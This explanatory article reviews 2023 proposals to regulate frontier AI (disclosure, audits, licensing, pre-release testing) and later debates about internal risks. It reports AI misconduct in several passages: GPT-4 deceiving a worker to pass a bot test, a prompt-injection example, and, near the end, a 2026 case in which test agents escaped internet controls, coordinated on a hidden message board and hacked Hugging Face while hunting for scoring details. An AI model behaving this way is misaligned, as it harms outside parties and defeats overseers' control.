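# The 2023 calls to regulate advanced AI: transparency, audits and oversight before release

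## The calls for regulation in 2023

In 2023, researchers, campaign groups, legislators and AI companies proposed new rules for the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some wanted companies to publish information about their systems or register them with a government. Others wanted tests before release, audits by outside experts, or a licence that an authority could withdraw. Many of them complained that a handful of companies were building powerful systems in private, and that no public authority had reliable information about what those systems could do.

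### Models, developers and releases

A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data, such as much of the text on the web, that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model can power a chatbot, a programming assistant and a search engine. European lawmakers more often use the term "general-purpose AI". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of technology, uses that term in its brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) for any system that can do, or be adapted to do, a variety of tasks, even if it wasn't specifically trained for some of them. The institute used the term the same way in *AI Act Trilogues* (2023), its advice to European negotiators, and counted foundation models as general-purpose AI.

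*Frontier AI* means the most capable foundation models at a given time, those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A frontier model one year may look ordinary the next. People often compare models by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

The *developer* is the company or group that trains the model. A *release* makes the model available to people outside the developer. The developer may put the model in a product, sell access through an interface that other firms' software can call, or publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. A model whose weights are published has *open weights*, and anyone can download, run and change it. Many writers say "deployment" instead of "release". Developers also use their own models internally, often for some time before release, and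 a rule that takes effect only at release does not cover that use.

### Why ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the debate

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By that spring, millions of people were using products built on such models (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Josh Hawley said the committee could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

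GPT-4 was also a concrete example of the information outsiders lacked. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used to train the model, so the Future of Life Institute had to rely on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI had used about 700% more than the developer of the next closest model. The public also did not know what data OpenAI had used. Public knowledge of GPT-4's dangers came largely from OpenAI, whose safety document described the model deceiving a freelance worker into solving a test designed to keep bots out.

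No American law required OpenAI to test the model, though Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the senators that the company had spent more than six months on evaluations and outside testing before release. The United States had only a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators were already arguing over whether it should cover general-purpose models. Kak, West and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that the new releases gave that argument "renewed urgency".

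### The pause letter and its critics

The first widely noticed demand of the year was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and published about a week later. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565.

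During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also expected governments to create new regulatory authorities for AI, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, introduce watermarks to identify synthetic media, set up an auditing and certification system, establish liability for harm, and fund safety research.

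The case for a joint pause rested on competition. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff suggested that companies might like to slow down but feared losing ground to rivals, so a commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure on each. The staff had no exact definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" and proposed training compute as a stand-in. They also admitted that people had added false names to the list of signatories after the letter leaked early. They argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that it was also too short for the regulation they wanted. They hoped the demand for a pause would build political will, but no general pause followed.

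Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models. On 31 March 2023 the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) accused the institute of fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" while ignoring harms already under way. They named worker exploitation, the taking of data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of digital minds shifts responsibility from the people who build the systems to the systems themselves. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the institute's priorities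 served its own supporters and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

These critics also wanted a law to hold developers accountable for what their products produced. It would require them to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to make clear when people were looking at synthetic media. The critics wanted the people most affected by AI systems, such as migrants, gig workers and artists, to have a say in the rules. The institute answered that it shared the concern about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and that work on present and future risks need not compete. Both sides wanted some of the same measures, including watermarking. They disagreed about which harms should take priority, and the answer affects what developers would have to disclose. A regulator needs to know where training data came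 from to address exploited labour and stolen data, but needs the results of tests for dangerous capabilities to address the risk of weapons.

### The April briefs

On 12 April the Future of Life Institute turned its list of demands into seven recommendations, the first of which was mandatory outside auditing. This would cover models that are general-purpose, take large amounts of compute to train, or are intended for use where people's rights or wellbeing are at stake. Accredited auditors would test each system against a range of benchmarks, including tests for possible use as a weapon and for unethical behaviour. They would certify a system only if the developer showed that it had taken suitable measures against the risks and had disclosed the risks that remained. The developer could not release the system without this certificate. The institute based the scheme on the "conformity assessments"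 in the draft European law.

The second recommendation would apply earlier, before training. Governments would require a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone could access large amounts of specialised computing power. To enforce this, they would monitor data centres, require sellers of chips and cloud computing to verify their customers' identities, and have chips report unauthorised large training runs. The institute argued that computing power is easier to govern than talent, data or algorithms because it is measurable and few companies supply the advanced chips.

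The third recommendation was a national AI agency with power to set the threshold for oversight, demand reports and impact assessments, act on the risks it found, and publish general lessons from them. The other four concerned strict liability for developers (liability without proof of negligence), watermarks to trace leaked models, more public money for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. Leaks were a recent concern. Meta had given researchers restricted access to a language model called LLaMA, and in early March someone had put it on the internet.

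Two days later, according to Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a New York policy research centre, published its own brief on the European Union's AI Act. Gebru was among its lead authors, and more than 50 people and organisations signed it. The brief addressed whether the Act should cover general-purpose models themselves or only the firms that put them to particular uses. The institute argued for covering the product's whole life, starting with development, because developers choose the data and the design, and firms further down the chain lack the access and resources to correct every flaw they inherit. If the law left developers out, they could profit from a distant application while escaping responsibility for it, perhaps with only a standard legal disclaimer. However, the institute was wary of prescribing tests, because researchers still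 disagreed about how to evaluate such models and a narrow official method could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise".

### The Senate hearing of 16 May

American legislators took up the same questions a month later. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* (2023) reported that two committees of the European Parliament had by then voted for draft AI rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, opened the hearing with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Altman; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

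Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Second, he proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can replicate itself and escape onto other computers. Third, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who would report whether a model met the standards.

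In other answers, Altman said he wanted licences not for what models could do in 2023 but for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He also wanted to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source projects. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest dividing line, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents.

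Marcus proposed a safety review before any widespread release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. The developer would have to make a case that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. He also called for a "nimble monitoring agency" that would keep watching products after release and could recall them, and for public funding of research on trustworthy AI. He pressed harder than Altman for disclosure of training data, arguing that the main scientific puzzle about these models is how far they generalise beyond what they have memorised. If test questions appear in the training data, a good score may reflect memory alone, and outsiders cannot tell without knowing what the data contained.

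Montgomery disagreed with both men about what the law should regulate. She asked Congress for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, which the law would clearly define. Under her proposal, companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and would carry out impact assessments, including tests for bias, before high-risk uses. She saw no need for a new agency, since existing ones could already act in their own fields. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, however, she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

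Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that rules based on use are hard to apply to a system with no single use, since a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for something close to election fraud. Senator Chris Coons objected that existing agencies lacked resources and legal powers. The AI Now Institute had made much the same case against regulating only applications, but it did not support Altman's alternative. In remarks the institute republished, its managing director, Sarah Myers West, said after the hearing that his suggestions did not go far enough and should have included limits on police use of AI and on biometric data. She also connected the senators' friendly tone to private events such as a dinner Altman had held for lawmakers. She thought executives were encouraging the idea that AI was too difficult for Congress to understand, and that this moved accountability from elected representatives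 to the industry.

Two weeks later Altman joined Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories proposed no rules, which probably made it easier for company heads and their critics to sign together.

### From the senators' framework to "Managing AI Risks"

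More detailed plans appeared over the summer and autumn. In July, researchers published the paper "Frontier AI Regulation", and leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. On 8 September, Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, announced a one-page framework for an American AI law (Inside Privacy, 2023).

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office centred on an independent oversight body. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, would have to register with it, as would developers of models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that sought licences. Strict conflict-of-interest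 rules for its staff were meant to guard against regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the firms they oversee.

The senators proposed transparency rules alongside licensing. Developers would disclose essential information about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies building on their models, and would give independent researchers the data to evaluate performance. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. Victims could sue over harm from AI, and export controls would keep advanced models and hardware from adversary nations. The senators went further than Altman, who had told them that licences were for future systems, by naming a model his company was already selling.

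Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) was still labeled "proposed" in a September 2024 copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. PYMNTS later reported on a new bill from the same two senators for federal oversight of the most advanced systems, which conflicted with a White House policy of largely unrestricted development.

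President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England in early November. That summit mandated what is now the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Shortly before the summit, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors had circulated a paper that became known as "Managing AI Risks". Several of them, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yuval Noah Harari, had signed the pause letter in the spring. *Science* published the paper's final version in May 2024, and the details below come from that version.

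In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed requirements that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed, so that people who disagreed about the pace of AI could still agree on the policy. They did not ask for a pause. Governments would monitor supercomputer use and require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and register key information on frontier systems and their data throughout the systems' life. Outside auditors would work on site from the start of development, with access to a model's inner workings and permission to train it further to bring out hidden abilities.

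Some of those calling for regulation doubted that testing alone would be enough. Evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or some extra training may reveal it. They therefore wanted developers to bear the burden of proof and submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Governments would set the limits and have experts check the argument. They also wanted governments to be prepared to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable future systems.

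### The proposals compared

The table sets the main proposals against five mechanisms. A dash means that the proposal had no distinct measure of that kind.

| Proposal | Publication | Registration | Testing before release | Audits | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter (March) | – | Tracking of capable systems and large compute | Shared protocols to establish safety | Outside experts audit the protocols | – (moratorium if companies do not pause) |
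| Gebru and colleagues (March) | Training data and model architectures | – | – | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute, policy brief (April) | Remaining risks; general lessons from assessments | Reports to a national agency | Benchmarks for dangerous and unethical behaviour | Mandatory, by accredited auditors | Certificate before release; risk assessment before large-scale compute |
| Altman (May) | Test results, strengths and weaknesses | – | Specific tests a model must pass | Mandatory, by independent experts | Yes, above a capability threshold |
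| Marcus (May) | Training data; "nutrition labels" | – | Safety review on the model of drug approval | Review by outside scientists | Yes, on the strength of a safety case |
| Montgomery (May) | Training data and model performance | – | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | – | Potentially, for some tools |
| Blumenthal and Hawley (September) | Disclosures to users; public database | Yes | Condition of a licence | By the oversight body | Yes |
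| Bengio and colleagues (October) | – | Yes, throughout a system's life | Evaluations and safety cases | External, from the start of development | Governments should be ready to license future systems |

Nearly everyone who called for regulation wanted some form of scrutiny before release, and a majority wanted developers to publish more. But proposals for audits differed on who should conduct them. Blumenthal and Hawley gave the task to a public body, while Altman wanted auditors independent of both the company and the agency. Altman, whose company had the best-known model, also supported licensing. His support fed the suspicion, voiced by West among others, that the industry was helping to write its own rules.

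### What specialists thought

A survey that spring measured support for many of these ideas among people who worked on them. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, Schuett and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 specialists to respond to 50 statements about what "AGI labs", such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at such companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, with some overlap. They rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2).

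A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that the companies should assess risks before deployment, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and commission third-party model audits. The researchers chose people for their record in AGI safety and governance, so the results reflect opinion within one small field, not among the general public. They thought their list was probably biased towards people they knew. They also suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, since it is easier to endorse audits in principle than a specific audit by a specific auditor. The statements concerned what companies should do, so a respondent could agree with all of them and still oppose a law.

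Support was weaker for statements that involved a government. Average support was 1.1 for registering large training runs in advance with "an appropriate state actor" and 0.9 for notifying one before deployment, compared with 1.9 for risk assessment before deployment. On notification, company staff averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5, though with groups this small the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues had deliberately not specified which state actor they meant, and they speculated that this uncertainty had reduced support for registering training runs.

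## Why regulators would need to see a system before its release

The fullest argument for scrutiny before release appeared in July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was written by 24 people from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought regulators needed more *regulatory visibility*, meaning access to reliable information about who is building which models, what those models can do and how people use them. They wanted that access to begin while a developer was still building the model.

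### The argument in steps

The case for looking before release has five premises:

1. Developers know far more about their models than governments do.
2. A model can have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not predict and that tests did not find.
3. The safeguards on a released model can fail.
4. A model, or a close equivalent, can spread quickly through publication, copying or theft, and nobody can then recall it.
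5. Some of the possible harms are so severe that penalties or compensation afterwards would not be an adequate remedy.

Governments need some information about an AI system before its release, because information they receive only afterward may come too late for anyone to prevent serious harm.

Anderljung and colleagues concentrated on premises 2, 3 and 4, which they called the "unexpected capabilities", "deployment safety" and "proliferation" problems. Premise 5 narrows the argument. Plenty of software has hidden faults and spreads fast, and courts and regulators usually deal with the damage afterwards. The group wanted special rules only for models that might, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, enable catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control. They did not think any model on the market in 2023 had reached that level, but thought regulators should assume the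 next generation might.

### Unexpected capabilities

As a developer adds computing power and data, a model's average error tends to fall smoothly, but its skill at a particular task can jump suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues cited modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, though they acknowledged that some researchers dispute this reading of the results. Even without sudden jumps, they expected surprises because a general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than anyone can test.

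A model can also become more capable after its release. Customers *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on their own data, or connect it to tools such as search engines. Users find better ways to phrase questions. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably. Users also find faults, as when one discovered, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

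This evidence also counts against relying on inspection before release. If users keep discovering what testers missed, releasing a model reveals more about it. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. They therefore wanted developers to repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly after release, perhaps every three months, and to remain able to withdraw a model at short notice.

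### Safeguards that fail

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find wording that gets round the refusals. Attackers can also target someone else's assistant through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient might contain instructions that make an AI email assistant send the recipient's data to the attacker.

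Removing a dangerous skill often does not solve the problem, because the same skill has good uses. A model that can write persuasive copy for a company can also write it for a propagandist, and the developer may be unable to tell the two apart. Developers also cannot design safeguards specifically for a capability they do not know about.

### How fast models spread

In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run. Many more people could therefore misuse a model than build one. Anderljung and colleagues collected five examples of how quickly AI capabilities had spread.

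| Original model | What happened next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Nvidia published it, and fake social media accounts used its pictures later that year | Immediate |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted the weights online, against Meta's terms | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers trained an imitation, Alpaca, for less than $600 | About 3 months |
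| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | Other researchers built and published a similar model, OpenFold | About 2 years |

The group warned that these cases were not necessarily typical, and some are weaker evidence than others. StyleGAN and LLaMA are the only cases in which the original model itself spread. DeepMind built Gopher itself, and a leading laboratory catching up with its rival is a different concern from a criminal obtaining a dangerous model. Alpaca cost little to make, but later research suggested that models trained by its method do not match the abilities of the models they imitate.

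Meta's LLaMA model leaked about a week after the company announced it. A regulator that first heard of the model from the announcement would have had only that week to act. Thieves might also steal a model before its developer announces it.

### Four routes to visibility

Anderljung and colleagues described four ways for a government to learn more. It could set up a framework for companies to voluntarily disclose information, including documents about their models and how they built them. It could make disclosure compulsory, as American securities law does for companies' annual and quarterly financial reports. It could audit developers against established safety standards, directly or through third parties. And it could protect employees who take safety-critical information to the authorities.

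Regulators can learn about an AI system through voluntary disclosure, legally required reporting, audits and whistleblowers, and these routes make up for one another's weaknesses. Under a voluntary scheme, a company chooses what to disclose. A legal duty makes every developer answer the same questions, but officials still depend on the company's own account. An auditor can check that account, and a whistleblower can reveal something that managers hid or ignored. A government could use any of the four before or after release, so choosing a route does not determine when regulators see the system.

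### The 2021 proposal to monitor AI

Concern about governments' lack of information predates ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously track the capabilities and effects of AI systems, much as they do inflation or road traffic. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and later co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation"; Jack Clark was at Anthropic. They thought companies had caught governments off guard with facial recognition and deepfake video, although officials could have followed the research behind both for years.

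Under Whittlestone and Clark's plan, officials would test AI products already on sale, follow research papers and scores on standard tests, and estimate how much computing power each advance used. There was a precedent in 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do this sort of measurement continuously. A sudden rise in research on AI for cyberattacks, for instance, might prompt a government to spend more on defence. They predicted that without such a system, companies' informational advantage would grow and surprised politicians would pass "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed" laws.

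Whittlestone and Clark did not ask for access before release. In a footnote they said governments would look at what was commercially available and seek no more information than an ordinary customer could get, though elsewhere they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats. Their approach works well in a field where developers publish their research. Officials would learn less from it once a developer withheld basic facts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's training data and compute, and next to nothing about a model that no customer had seen. Compulsory reports and audits would give officials this information, but they involve the intrusion into companies' affairs that Whittlestone and Clark had avoided.

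### Needing information, needing it early, and stopping a release

People can agree that governments need information about AI but disagree about when governments need it and what they should be able to do with it.

The claim that governments need information requires only premise 1, that developers know much more than governments do, and the ordinary assumption that informed officials make better rules. Whittlestone and Clark's proposal supports only this claim.

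Governments need the information before release only if waiting is dangerous, which depends on how quickly a model can spread and how severe the harm could be. When a company offers a model only through its own website or a paid interface, it can change the safeguards or switch the model off, and a regulator could learn a good deal from early problems. The case for early information is strongest for models with open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. For other models, it depends more on how likely theft is and how much damage users could do before the company reacted. Officials would also need test results, because a developer's description of its model will leave out any unexpected capabilities or weak safeguards the developer has missed.

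The case for letting regulators *stop* a release depends on all five premises and several more. Officials must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Developers must sometimes be unwilling to hold back a dangerous model themselves, perhaps because a rival is about to release its own. The power must also do less harm than the releases it prevents. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about this power, and would consider licences only for the riskiest activities.

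In August 2026, *The Closing Window* repeated the argument for visibility, warning that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It proposed compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers. It also conceded that standard tests often fail to capture important capabilities. A government could therefore receive all these reports and still not know when to intervene.

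### Should rules apply to models or to their uses?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, compared AI to computers and pens in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). These tools can serve almost any purpose, and nobody asks their makers to guarantee that buyers will do no harm with them. Howard began the essay as an attempt to find weaknesses in "Frontier AI Regulation", and Anderljung and colleagues thanked him for his feedback on their paper.

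Howard argued that a model only turns one set of numbers into another and cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be a harmful activity. He wanted the law to regulate high-risk applications, such as those in medicine, and hold the people responsible for them liable. Christina Montgomery of IBM had asked the Senate for much the same in May. Howard would also require anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and would require safety checks and audits in advance for some kinds of infrastructure.

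Anderljung and colleagues accepted that rules for particular sectors were valuable but thought they would miss some of the most severe risks. A health regulator can inspect a hospital that uses AI to read scans, but it has no such power over a terrorist or a hostile government. Officials also cannot list all the risky users in advance, because a general-purpose model may have dangerous capabilities that nobody has noticed.

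Howard proposed protecting the targets. If someone could use a laboratory machine that prints DNA to make a dangerous pathogen, he wanted governments to secure those machines, which he considered a large job but smaller and less invasive than controlling the world's computers. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders, so the disagreement is about how much such measures can achieve. They look most promising where an attacker has to buy from a few identifiable suppliers. They offer less protection against cyberattacks, which can start from any computer and exploit flaws the defenders have not found.

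Howard thought regulation could require developers to publish how they built their models and datasets, much as food companies label their products. He objected mainly to rules that would make developers prove a model safe before releasing it.

### Effects that appear only after release

Many concerns about AI depend on how millions of people use it. Whittlestone and Clark's examples included recommendation systems that draw people towards extreme views. A laboratory test can show that a system recommends certain videos, but it would be hard to learn from one how years of those recommendations affect a population. Companies also keep updating their products, so an inspection soon goes out of date.

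Anderljung and colleagues largely agreed. They wrote that regulators must keep studying how a model's capabilities interact with institutions and incentives, as well as understanding the capabilities themselves. They saw checks before release as one stage of oversight, followed by monitoring.

The objection holds if a single inspection is expected to settle whether a model is good for society, since studying wider social effects takes different methods and evidence from real use. It has less force against the narrower aim of finding out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because testers can look for that ability before the public uses the model.

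### Leaks and abuse of power

A government that knows the secrets of every leading developer is an attractive target for spies. Test results could show an enemy which models are worth stealing. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, acknowledged that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and that secrecy about a model gives it some protection.

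Anderljung and colleagues proposed that regulators collect only clearly necessary information, set rules for how long to keep it, limit access to a few staff and keep it secure. These precautions are sensible, but the first is hard to apply when a system may have unexpected capabilities, because regulators who don't know what danger to look for can't be confident about which information is necessary.

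Apart from leaks, officials might abuse their position to favour certain companies or serve a narrow political interest. Anderljung and colleagues warned particularly about corrupt and authoritarian governments. They also feared regulatory capture, since regulators would depend on the industry for expertise. They called for institutional checks on the regulator and for detailed advice from academics and civil society before any rules took effect, but left open which body should hold the powers. The risk of abuse grows with those powers, since any agency that receives reports can misuse what it learns, and one that can also block a release can punish a company that displeases the government.

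### Whether openness protects better than secrecy

Howard thought that strict safety rules would create a dangerous concentration of power. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, so a company could satisfy a demand for safety only by keeping the full model to itself and giving everyone else a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff would then have far more capable tools than the public or even the government supposed to regulate the company. Others would try to catch up by theft or bribery, or by spending the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train a model like GPT-4. Howard feared that the few groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

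He preferred to let many people have the best models. Open-source software already runs much of the internet, and its users find and repair flaws that a single company might miss. Open models could help AI safety in the same way, by letting experts in computer security or biological weapons study the risks and share their work. He admitted that open source was not a "silver bullet", but argued that most people would use such models to create and protect.

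Anderljung and colleagues also considered open models an important public good, partly because they allow academics to hold developers to account. But they thought developers should delay publishing models with the most dangerous capabilities until they could show that doing so was safe, much as security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has had time to fix it. Howard replied that an open model can never meet that condition, because anyone can retrain it for a new purpose. He was probably right. If so, the condition would effectively ban open weights for any model that officials judged dangerous enough.

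Howard's objection is therefore strong against a power to stop releases, but much weaker against a duty to inform governments. A developer can tell a government about a model, hand over its test results and still publish the weights the following week. Howard also shared the concern in premise 1, since he worried that companies knew things governments did not.

### Is release already too late?

METR argued in January 2025 that powerful AI can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before release makes good sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. But thieves can steal an AI system before its release, and employees can misuse it in secret. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also pursue goals nobody intended, and might do so during training. METR still considered testing before release necessary,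 but wanted companies to look for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies use models internally and try them out on small groups before a wide release, and may never release some models at all. They suggested testing during training, when developers often save intermediate copies of a model anyway.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards removed. The agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the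 attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information on how the test was scored. The model chiefly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

The break-in also makes premise 1 look too simple. OpenAI had relevant information before any government did, but had not understood it. In late May, one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. A duty to report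 known incidents would have given officials only what the company had recognised by then. An outside auditor with access to the agents' records might have seen more.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, already required large developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The bill's definition of such risk covered the development and storage of a model as well as its deployment, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. But a risk counted as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that the reporting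 rules cover a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and that the public learned the details from OpenAI and the investigators it had let in. OpenAI had set the limits of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report.

The case poses a problem for Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful. He could answer that OpenAI was using the model when it ran the test, and that the weights would have done nothing on their own. But if testing counts as use, rules about use must also cover what developers do in private, and the line between regulating models and regulating uses becomes much less clear.

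Events gave more support to his position on openness. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's defenders first tried a model from a leading American laboratory, but its built-in restrictions hampered their work, and they then turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face a less restricted model through a programme for approved users. This is good evidence that defenders need access to capable models and may need it quickly, but it does not show that developers should keep governments uninformed before a release.

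After the attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, an executive at AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the cost could make it harder for new companies to compete with established ones, but that the protections might still be needed. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's wider position. The company wanted developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose systems their models broke into during development or evaluation, and it supported federal reporting of other serious incidents.

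OpenAI also said it had introduced a compulsory check on the behaviour of its Astra model before wider internal use, close to the minimum METR had recommended in 2025. Even that may come too late for some risks. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during safety testing. The first message on the agents' improvised board dated from a training run in May. Someone would have to monitor training to catch behaviour like that, and a government that wanted to see it too would need much more continuous access to a company's work than most of the 2023 proposals had asked for.

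## Deciding which AI systems the rules cover

Any law that makes developers publish information, register a model, run tests or apply for a licence has to define which developers it covers. If it covers too many, small firms must file paperwork about harmless models, and officials receive more reports than they can read. If it covers too few, a dangerous model can reach the public before anyone in government has looked at it. Developers also need to know whether the law applies to a model while they can still test it before release.

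### Five possible criteria

Lawmakers can decide which models the rules cover based on the computing power used to train them, their measured capabilities or their number of users. They can also consider the company's size or spending, or the area in which people use the system.

Capability is the criterion closest to the worry behind the 2023 proposals, and Sam Altman told the Senate that he preferred it. But learning what a model can do requires testing it, so officials would need test results before they could decide whether the developer had to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the EU's AI Act, rejected a precise list of capabilities as unfeasible and relied mainly on compute.

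The number of users is a better guide to a model's effects on society, but a developer has no users to count before release and cannot count the people running copies of an open-weight model. Under the AI Act, user numbers are one factor the Commission considers when deciding whether to add a model to the strictest category, and 10,000 registered business users in the EU count as evidence of the model's reach.

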